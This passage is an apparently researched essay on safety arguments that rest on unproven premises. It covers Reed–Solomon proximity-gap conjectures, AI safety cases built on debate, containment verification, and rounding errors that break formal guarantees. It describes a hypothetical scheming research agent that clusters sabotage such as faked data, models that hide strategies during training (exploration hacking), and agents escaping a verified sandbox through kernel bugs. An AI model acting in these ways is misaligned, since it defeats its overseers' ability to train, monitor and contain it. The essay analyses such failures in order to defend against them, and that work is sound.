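The first answers of the year were negative. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, gave a simple counterexample for codes whose evaluation points form a multiplicative subgroup, the kind of set that FRI needs. The failure begins about 1/log n below capacity, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the code, so using a larger field does not narrow the zone. It does reduce the harm, because the number of close combinations in the counterexample is only a power of n, and a random z is less likely to hit one of them in a larger field.

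A positive answer came in September, when Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, proved that over prime fields, at any fixed margin below capacity, the list of nearby codewords grows no faster than a power of n. The paper also proves a strong form of correlated agreement at the same distances. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) also solved the list-decoding problem in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity*. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026), which appeared in October, addresses both list decoding and correlated agreement.

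These theorems do not contradict the counterexamples. The zone in which the gaps fail narrows as codes get longer, and eventually it is narrower than any fixed margin, such as 1%. Jeronimo's theorem applies only to codes that are long enough, and the length required may depend on the margin.

The conjecture as Ben-Sasson and colleagues stated it is false, but a weaker version with a fixed margin is true, at least over prime fields. This settles much of the mathematics, but an engineer needs a number for a particular code. With n = 2^20 and 2^124 possible challenges, a list of length n² would leave 84 bits of security, while a list of length n⁶ would leave only 4, even though both lengths are powers of n. The systems that Fenzi and Sanso studied also use extension fields, which a theorem about prime fields does not cover.

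The Ethereum Foundation had already started work on the concrete question in August, when its *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a public challenge about one fixed Reed–Solomon problem. Anyone can use AI agents to seek a better lower bound on the problem's security, measured in bits. Lean's kernel checks each submission, another program checks that the theorem is the one the organisers asked for, and accepted proofs raise the public score towards a target of 128. With each improvement, engineers can use a guarantee that depends less on unproven conjectures.

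### Provable security only

On 18 December 2025, about six weeks after the first refutations, the Foundation asked teams building proof systems for Ethereum to stop counting conjectured bits of security. Kadianakis wrote that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, which would reduce an attacker's work by a factor of about a million. He called provable security the only reasonable way forward and set the target at 128 bits.

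To compare systems on equal terms, the Foundation built soundcalc, a program that takes the parameters of a proof system and estimates its security from the latest proven bounds and known attacks. Teams were to enter their systems into soundcalc by the end of February 2026. They were to reach 100 bits of provable security with a final proof of at most 600 KiB by the end of May, and 128 bits with at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. More security usually requires a longer proof, so raising it makes the size limit harder to meet. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* interpreted the May target as a quiet retreat from an earlier demand that systems reach 128 bits from the start.

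The bits of security that soundcalc reports are reliable only if the program is correct, and they apply only to the components it evaluates. In February, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) announced in *zkEVM Security Sprint* that soundcalc could also evaluate lookups, which these systems use to connect their parts. They warned that a system can be unsound even when each of its components is sound, and asked every team for a document that explains how its parts fit together and ends with a security argument for the complete system. Symbolic Software (2026) has been working on a version of soundcalc in Lean.

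At least one team met the deadline more than three months early. On 10 February, Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced provable 100-bit security for OpenVM, a system for proving the execution of ordinary programs. In August the Ethereum Foundation still wrote that the 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems "holds in full only if the conjectures do". It had moved the deadline for the final milestone forward to early December 2026, to leave time for review before the holidays.

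Ethereum's safety does not yet depend on these proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that in October OpenVM was proving blocks on a test network faster than the network produced them, but validators were also still executing the transactions.

### Whether to accept conjectured parameters

The argument for conjectured parameters is that they keep proofs smaller and faster to check. zkSecurity estimates that moving to fully proven parameters doubles proof size and verification time, though the prover's work hardly changes. Size matters because every node has to receive the proof in time. The proven parameters would protect users against an attack that nobody knows how to carry out.

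Real failures have come from setup and coding errors rather than from the conjectures. zkSecurity reported that the first two known exploits of live systems in this field both came from verifiers whose operators had left out the last step of the setup. White-hat hackers took about $1.5 million in one case, and a thief took 5 ether (Ethereum's currency) in the other. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a critical bug in a library of OpenVM, which has 100 bits of proven security. The bug let a malicious prover forge a type of equation that programs using the library rely on. The proof system itself was sound, so calculating its security bits would not have revealed the bug. A team with a fixed budget could reasonably spend it on checking the code first.

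An error in a shared conjecture is harder to contain than a bug. The Foundation plans to deal with bugs by making nodes wait for several proofs from independently written systems, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But if those systems all rely on the same conjecture, they can all fail together.

People had also used these conjectures far more than they had tried to break them. The conjecture went unrefuted for five years while companies built on it, even though the counting argument that refutes it near capacity takes only a few lines. Existing published results already implied that one of the three conjectures Crites and Stewart disproved was false. Five years without a refutation was therefore much weaker evidence than the decades of attempts to factor large numbers.

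Systems with proven parameters still assume that the hash function is secure, but designers of hash-based systems generally regard this as a safer assumption than those behind the alternatives. Abrams (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, that the Ethereum Foundation was urging users of Tornado Cash, a privacy application that uses a different kind of proof, to withdraw their money because today's computers could attack the cryptography behind it.

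The Ethereum Foundation's rule seems right for Ethereum, because a forger could steal without limit and the drawback of following the rule is a proof twice the size. The case is weaker where a forged proof could do little harm, or where someone routinely reruns the computation before anything irreversible happens. A team could reasonably use conjectured parameters in those cases if it avoids the range where the conjectures have been refuted, reports the proven bits of security alongside the conjectured bits, and can quickly increase the number of queries if another paper weakens the conjectures.

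## AI safety arguments with unproven premises

The proximity-gap conjectures were exact statements, so when some of them were disproved, engineers could work out which parameters were no longer justified and by how many bits they fell short. Few premises of AI safety arguments are that exact. Some are mathematical, some are claims about how trained models or human judges behave, and some are promises about how a company will run the system.

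### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketched a debate safety case for a research agent that might sabotage the AI company using it, for example by faking data. The agent does one or two weeks of human labour in about 12 hours in an offline data centre, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

People can't check that much work directly, which is why its training relies on debate. One debater defends an answer, the other attacks it, and they narrow the dispute step by step until the human judge (or a model that imitates human judges) can settle the small point that remains. The winner gets the reward. The safety case makes four main claims:

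1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly larger bound, ε, because the developers keep debating the agent's actions and retraining it.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

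In the last claim, Buhl and colleagues infer safety from an error rate. They assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions within one run. As an invented example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. The agent then makes one error per run on average. If errors were independent, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more.

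But the argument also has to cover a scheming agent, whose errors may not be independent. Such an agent could behave perfectly for nine runs, take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still average 0.1%. A bound on the average therefore guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in at most one run in ten. Lowering this to one in a million by the same reasoning would require an ε of one in 100 million. Otherwise the developers need a separate reason to think that bad actions won't cluster. Retraining helps if it happens often enough to interrupt a cluster. The sketch's extra check on the finished paper also helps, because the developers use the paper only if it survives several debates in a row.

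The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Training can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries. If a debater never tries a strong counterargument, training will look finished although a better strategy exists. A model might avoid trying such a strategy on purpose, to keep training from changing it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models. One proposed test is to freeze the agent and train its opponent further. If the agent's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee.

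Even an honest learner could settle into a poor local equilibrium. The sketch's evidence against this is weak, because it comes from small games whose strategies fit in a table. Algorithms can solve such games quickly, but debate between neural networks is not one of them. Resolution, a nonprofit that several of the institute's alignment researchers helped to found in 2026, wants to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. It plans to assume what it needs about the training process and does not aim to prove such results for neural networks. It hopes to gain confidence from the theorems "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". That could be reasonable if small departures from the hypotheses do little harm, but this is a further empirical claim that the theorems do not support.

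The second claim depends on good human input. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit a systematic bias. Developers can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers. Debate adds another risk because judges see only the final small points. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and no judge would see both uses.

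### Obfuscated arguments and stability

The second claim also fails if a debater can win with a false argument that is too hard to refute. Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's authors, told 80,000 Hours that this problem came to light in debates Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that both sides suspected was wrong, because neither could find the flaw.

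For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 2,048-bit composite number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten intervals, and claim that each interval contains no factor. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that one of the ten claims about intervals is false. But it would have to find a factor to say which one, and that is infeasible if the number is a well-chosen RSA modulus.

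*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off it was. In the example, Bob says that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument therefore earns her no reward if she can't locate the flaw either.

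This also works against correct arguments if they are delicate. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with 1,000 steps. Bob can insist that exactly one step is wrong, say he doesn't know which, and give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. His conclusion is completely wrong, but each of his estimates is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice earns almost nothing by challenging any of them.

The stability assumption excludes such cases. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. The 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000, because one bad step can ruin it. Now suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 studies of a drug show that it works, because 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability δ, the expected number of wrong ones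 is 66δ. The chance of 17 or more is then at most 66δ/17, or about 4δ, so ρ is about 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument and can answer all the subclaims. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using comparable computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable. So if stability fails, the protocol rejects some true claims but does not start to reward false ones, which makes it less useful but not directly less safe. Safety could still suffer indirectly if a company that needs an answer turns to a less careful method whenever debate fails to produce one.

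An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability, according to the July 2026 version. Three co-authors found and fixed the mistake. Buhl and colleagues had asked for a proof of this kind as evidence in the safety case, so a developer who cited the preprint would have had a gap in the mathematical part of the argument, which is supposed to be the most secure. The corrected theorem holds only on average over many questions rather than for each one, and Bob's effort contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

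*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to averages. In its protocol, Alice states an answer for every subclaim, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice lies about the 99 studies and says that 66 support her, at least 17 of the 66 are false, so a random pick exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, a single lie could change the conclusion, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

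Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, this minimum is about 1 in 1,000, so some 4,700 repetitions would catch a false claim with 99% probability. Checking the complete tree of subclaims would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. The stability limit therefore applies to every protocol of this kind until someone finds a way to use more than the judges' answers.

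Debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems has an incentive to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single untrusted AI, which proves its answer to a checker who asks a person only a few questions. This requires either a conclusion that stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong, which is a special case of stability, or human answers that follow a simple algebraic formula. Two of the paper's four protocols are secure only against a cheating AI with limited computing power. Using one of those would replace an assumption about the incentives of AI systems with a cryptographic one, which seems a good trade because cryptographers have far more experience in testing such assumptions.

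### Which premises a proof can discharge

The premises of the debate case are of different kinds, so they need different work:

| Premise | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters do not hold back good strategies | Empirical claim | No robust method for showing it |
| Training finds a global equilibrium | Empirical claim | No proof for neural networks |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Mathematical conjecture when Buhl and colleagues wrote | Proved for idealised debaters |
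| Enough useful questions have stable arguments | Empirical claim | Largely unknown |
| Human judges have little systematic bias | Empirical claim | Testable where the answers are known |
| Developers keep debating and retraining during use | Engineering promise | Depends on the company |
| The setting is low-stakes | Engineering promise about isolation, with an empirical estimate of Z | Depends on the data centre and on threat modelling |

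Researchers have settled much of the mathematical premise in about a year and a half, but little of the rest. More theorems about debate would not make the case much stronger until someone shows that a trained model plays the game the theorems describe. In June 2026, shortly before the corrected proof appeared, Irving said that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that this kind of oversight works for an AI that relies on superhuman heuristics. The later theorems don't fully resolve this problem, because they assume an honest prover that knows the right answer to every subclaim. A model that had learned good judgement from millions of examples might be unable to break that judgement down into subclaims.

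### Heuristic arguments

Fully proving a property of a large neural network may be infeasible, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for heuristic arguments, which use the network's structure to show that the property is likely.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a conjecture about when such arguments exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that extreme coincidences in mathematics have reasons. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

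ARC makes this precise using reversible circuits, networks of logic gates that never send two inputs to the same output. In a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The chance that none would is about 10^-445. If none do, some structure in the circuit is almost certainly responsible.

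The conjecture concerns circuits of every size, with 3n bits and n zeros. It is that a single fast checking program exists such that, for every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short text (in effect an explanation) makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no text does. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every coincidence of this kind has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The 99% version is weaker because the program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the coincidence, so its acceptance is strong evidence but not a proof.

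ARC cares about this because a trained network is also an extreme coincidence, in that it does far better on its training data than a random network would. If a complete explanation of that performance exists, researchers might also be able to use it to estimate how likely rare failures are. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss the problem 99.9% of the time. An explanation of how the network works could reveal the risk without anyone finding a bad input. It could also help detect when the network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

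The computational no-coincidence conjecture alone would not be enough for a safety case. It implies that short explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them, and it is about circuits rather than trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) narrowed the gap between circuits and trained networks a little in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if their activation function (the nonlinear step at each unit) averages to zero on normally distributed inputs, and they proposed such networks as a setting for the conjecture.

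The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. A safety case could then never replace the conjecture with a theorem, as users of Miller's test eventually could. A refutation would still be informative, since ARC called its belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda in a version of the post on the Alignment Forum. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with an additional plausible assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which are easier targets for sceptics. Refuting one of these would refute either the conjecture or the extra assumption.

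ARC has since moved to a goal that is easier to test. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the group's work, describes a "matching sampling principle", a newer conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Researchers can check the conjecture on one small network at a time, and a safety case could use a method that had passed many such checks even if the general principle remained unproven.

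### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general, three-part form for quantitative guarantees about AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

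The paper allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets its specification on every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, the verifier may give an estimate of that bound that approaches a correct value as computing time increases. The user then has to decide when to stop the computation, and the estimate could still be wrong at that point.

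Ordinary testing ranks below all of these. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing help, from which they infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass the test 37% of the time. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Some limits on testing also depend on unproven assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a result that, if a cryptographic hardness assumption holds, an attacker can hide a backdoor that is infeasible to detect without its trigger.

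The world model is probably the weakest condition in this scheme. Mathematicians can check a certificate, and people can read and debate a specification, although the paper concedes that terms such as "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise. But the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The seL4 proofs need a model of one processor, and even that is incomplete. An AI system that gives advice to millions of people would need a model of how they react. If the model omits a route to harm, that harm can still happen even though the certificate is valid.

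The framework calls for a cautious model, which should allow for more outcomes than can really occur. The model can combine several rival models and include uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. A proof that holds for all those possibilities also holds for the real world if the real world is among them, but caution can't establish that it is. Caution also has the same drawback as an unstable debate. The more a model allows for, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe, and if it allows for anything, nobody can prove any action safe. These limits make the approach most convincing for narrow systems, such as a controller for a machine with well-understood physics, and least convincing for a general-purpose agent.

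### Containment verification

A developer can avoid modelling the AI system and most of the world by proving something only about the software between them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The AI can act only by sending requests of a few fixed types, and the framework carries out or rejects each one. The gate in the earlier example works in much the same way.

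The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Moon and Varshney represent the AI as a procedure with no code, so the verifier must allow for every request the procedure could return. They prove that, for any sequence of requests, the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. The proof first shows that an abstract model of the framework always obeys the policy, then that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one.

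This removes most of the premises of the debate case. It doesn't matter whether the AI held back during training, whether its judges were biased or how intelligent it is. The guarantee would be just as good for a hostile model as for a friendly one. The conditions that remain concern ordinary software:

- The policy forbids everything that it should forbid.
- Every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity.
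- The small unverified part that turns the model's raw output into typed requests works correctly.
- Dafny's verifier is sound, and its compiler translates the verified program faithfully into Python. The verifier relies on an SMT solver, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" could undermine the proof, as under A2 in the gate example.

The theorem assumes effect exclusivity, which is hard to engineer. An agent that finds a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware can bypass the framework without contradicting the theorem. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain extra privileges. They recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox.

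The policy can also fail undetected. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs from a standard template, which had no field for the sensitive operations in one of their two test programs. When the models could see that program's code, they left the template's existing field empty, so a rule about every entry in the field was true only because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three further checks they had designed to catch meaningless specifications. A safety case that reported only "verified" would have hidden that nobody was monitoring those operations.

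The method also can't express whether a statement is true or an argument misleading. In the debate case, it could help prevent the research agent from escaping the data centre, but not from publishing faked results, because the agent is supposed to write papers. It also wouldn't restrict the agent much inside the data centre, because research requires running arbitrary code, and an interface that permits this permits nearly everything. The natural place for a verified layer is the exit, where it could ensure that only a document of limited size and fixed format leaves. The developers would still depend on debate, with all its premises, to find out whether the document is honest.

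## How rounding breaks a guarantee proved over the real numbers

Moon and Varshney's containment proof is about file names and lists of permitted tools, which a computer stores exactly. Proofs about missiles, probabilities and neural networks involve quantities that a computer usually has to round, so a guarantee can fail on the machine even when the proof is correct.

### How a computer adds two numbers

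A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its size, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Neighbours are 1 apart between 2^52 and 2^53, and 2 apart between 2^53 and 2^54.

To add two such numbers, the processor lines up their binary points, adds them and rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0. For example, 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so the processor rounds it to 2^53. Adding another 1 gives the same result, so (2^53 + 1) + 1 comes to 2^53. But 1 + 1 is exactly 2, so 2^53 + (1 + 1) comes to 2^53 + 2. A proof that regroups a sum therefore relies on a rule that doesn't hold for the processor's addition.

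Rounding also makes some results impossible. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows this with a toy format that has five significant binary digits. In that format, 6.5 + 4.5 and 6.5 + 4.75 both give 11, and no number added to 6.5 gives 2.125. Adding −4.5 gives 2, adding −4.25 gives 2.25, and the format has no number between −4.5 and −4.25. Anyone who sees 2.125 therefore knows the calculation did not start from 6.5, even if they don't know what number the program added.

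### The Patriot failure

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the software converted clock time into seconds.

The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the count was exact. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no finite binary expansion. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university's account, gives the binary value stored in the computer's 24-bit register as 0.00011001100110011001100. This is too small by 0.1 × 2^-20, which makes an error of about 9.5 × 10^-8 seconds per tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the converted time was 0.34 seconds behind.

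The radar looked for a missile only inside a "range gate", an area that the software predicted from the missile's speed and the time of its last detection. GAO calculated that the gate shifted by 55 metres after 8 hours of running and by 137 metres after 20 hours, when the target fell outside it. At Dhahran, after about 100 hours, the shift was 687 metres. (These figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

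Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that the slow clock alone doesn't explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software had converted both times in the same way, most of the error would have cancelled, and the prediction would have been off by less than 2 millimetres for each second between pulses. But programmers had recently added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and the programmers missed some. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full 0.34-second error remained.

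The designers also assumed, without verifying it, that soldiers would operate a battery for only a few hours at one site. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours, but officials assumed that other users did not run the system that long. They released a correction on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero.

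### Ariane 5

A number can also be too large for its format. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that a navigation unit's software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was larger than that, so the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

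The programmers knew that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large margin would keep the other three within range. One of the unprotected three was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

The programmers' reasoning amounted to a guarantee that the conversion would not fail if the horizontal bias stayed within the 16-bit range. They had written the software for Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the bias within that range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

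The board found no justification in the source code for the missing protection, and judged that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The conversion was not needed during flight, because it belonged to a function that was useful only before lift-off. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives.

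### Private data in the last digits

Differential privacy is a guarantee that rounding can break even when its proof over the real numbers is correct. It limits how much the answers to questions about a database can reveal about any one person. A randomized method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of answers on one is at most e^ε times its probability on the other. For ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105, so an answer reveals little about whether the person is in the database.

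The standard method for a count, such as the number of patients with a disease, is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/λ), where λ = 1/ε. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, and shifting the noise curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ) = e^ε. This proves the guarantee for real numbers.

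Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that ordinary programs do not produce true Laplace noise. They pick a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute λ ln U, with a random sign. U can take only certain evenly spaced values, often multiples of 2^-53. The rounded logarithm gives some outputs several times and skips others, so the noise has gaps. Adding the noise to different counts puts the gaps in different places. With λ = 3, the answer 1.5 + 2 × 2^-52 can arise if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0, while the reverse holds for 1.5 + 3 × 2^-52.

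Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. Mironov compared counts of 100 and 101 with λ = 1,000,000, which made the noise typically thousands of times larger than the count. One noisy answer should in theory change an observer's odds by at most about one part in a million, but it had an almost 40% chance of ruling out one of the two counts.

All four publicly available general-purpose systems for differential privacy had this flaw. Mironov attacked one of them, PINQ, by asking how many records began with each possible character, using the last digits of the answers to eliminate wrong counts, and then moving on to longer prefixes. The attack recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries. By PINQ's accounting, the total ε of these queries was below 10^-6, so they should have revealed almost nothing.

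Rounding the noise before adding it, an obvious repair, can make the problem worse. If two neighbouring databases give results that differ by 2^-33 and the noise is always a multiple of 2^-32, the two sets of possible answers do not overlap, so a single answer reveals which database produced it.

Mironov's snapping mechanism adds the noise, then rounds the sum to a multiple of Λ, the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ. It also clamps results to the range from -B to B, so every database has the same set of possible answers. For a quantity that one person can change by at most 1, Mironov proved that the mechanism achieves an ε of 1/λ + 2^-49 × B/λ, as long as B is between λ and 2^46 × λ. With λ = 10 and B about a million, ε rises from 0.1 by only about 2 × 10^-10. However, the answers are coarser, and in this example they are multiples of 16.

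The snapping mechanism is meant to repair the guarantee, but its proof assumes that the computer rounds every logarithm correctly, which many standard libraries don't ensure. The documentation of diffprivlib, a public Python library that offers the mechanism, recommends installing a special mathematics package for the most faithful implementation.

The proof also needs a correct limit on how much one person can change the result, and rounding can break that limit too. Mironov describes a program that starts with 2^30, subtracts 2^-23 from it 2^30 times, and correctly returns 2^30 − 128. If one person raises the starting value by 1, the gaps between the numbers the computer can represent are twice as wide. Rounding then cancels every subtraction, and the program returns 2^30 + 1, which is 129 more than before.

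Voráček and Hein report that OpenDP, a software framework for differential privacy, includes mechanisms revised to allow for rounding. But *Tiny bits matter*, by the privacy company Tumult, describes new attacks that followed Mironov's, so a library's noise may still be unsafe even if its developers say they have fixed the 2012 flaw.

### Certified radii that fail

The same kind of gap can invalidate a robustness certificate for a neural network. A certified radius R around an image guarantees that no change of length less than R alters the network's answer. Length here is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

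Randomized smoothing is a popular way to get such a radius. The program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the majority answer. If the winning answer has probability at least p, the certified radius is σ × Φ^-1(p), where Φ^-1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. The theorem works because the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, so a network that almost always gives one answer on copies of the first image must often give it on copies of the second. Since the program estimates p from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%.

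Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a single number x that breaks the guarantee. It outputs 1 if subtracting 210/255 from x and then adding it back gives exactly x, and 0 otherwise. In real arithmetic, the output is always 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it is almost always 1 when x is 210/255 plus noise, but only about 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, within which the majority output should stay 1. But at 0, which is 0.82 away, the majority output is 0. In effect, the classifier tests whether x could have come from adding noise to 210/255, much as Mironov tested which database an answer came from.

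The effect is stronger for images because each pixel value provides another test. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 and perfect accuracy on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. For each of these images, a change of length at most 1 altered the answer. They warned that a dishonest company that obtained the images for a certification test in advance could pass it by combining such a classifier with a normal network.

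Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for failures in models that nobody had designed to fail. They started with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their search moved the input towards that boundary by the certified radius and then tried neighbouring floating-point values. It found violations of the guarantee for about 50% of random classifiers when they measured the length of the change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and for about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that length. The lower figure is the better measure of false certificates, since rounding can make a change look shorter than it is. Many of the violations were tiny. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and a change of measured length 333.6087764918924 altered the answer.

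They also reported success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this, and suggested that repeated attempts with a random majority vote would sometimes succeed by luck. The rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per vote to 4.79% with 10,000, which is consistent with luck because more copies do not reduce rounding. The constructed classifiers are much stronger evidence that rounding can invalidate smoothing.

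Their repair for images rounds each noisy pixel value to a fixed grid and replaces the floating-point noise with random integers from the correct distribution, whose probabilities the program calculates in advance to high precision. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same noise for every image, but 31.70 seconds when it drew fresh noise for each one. On ordinary networks the certified radii hardly changed. On the one-number example, the certified radius fell from 1.26 to 0.6, which is below 0.82.

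Researchers still commonly present smoothing in its real-number form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), for example, introduces it with the standard formula for exact Gaussian noise. That is reasonable for explaining the method, but a safety case would also have to show how the program generates the noise.

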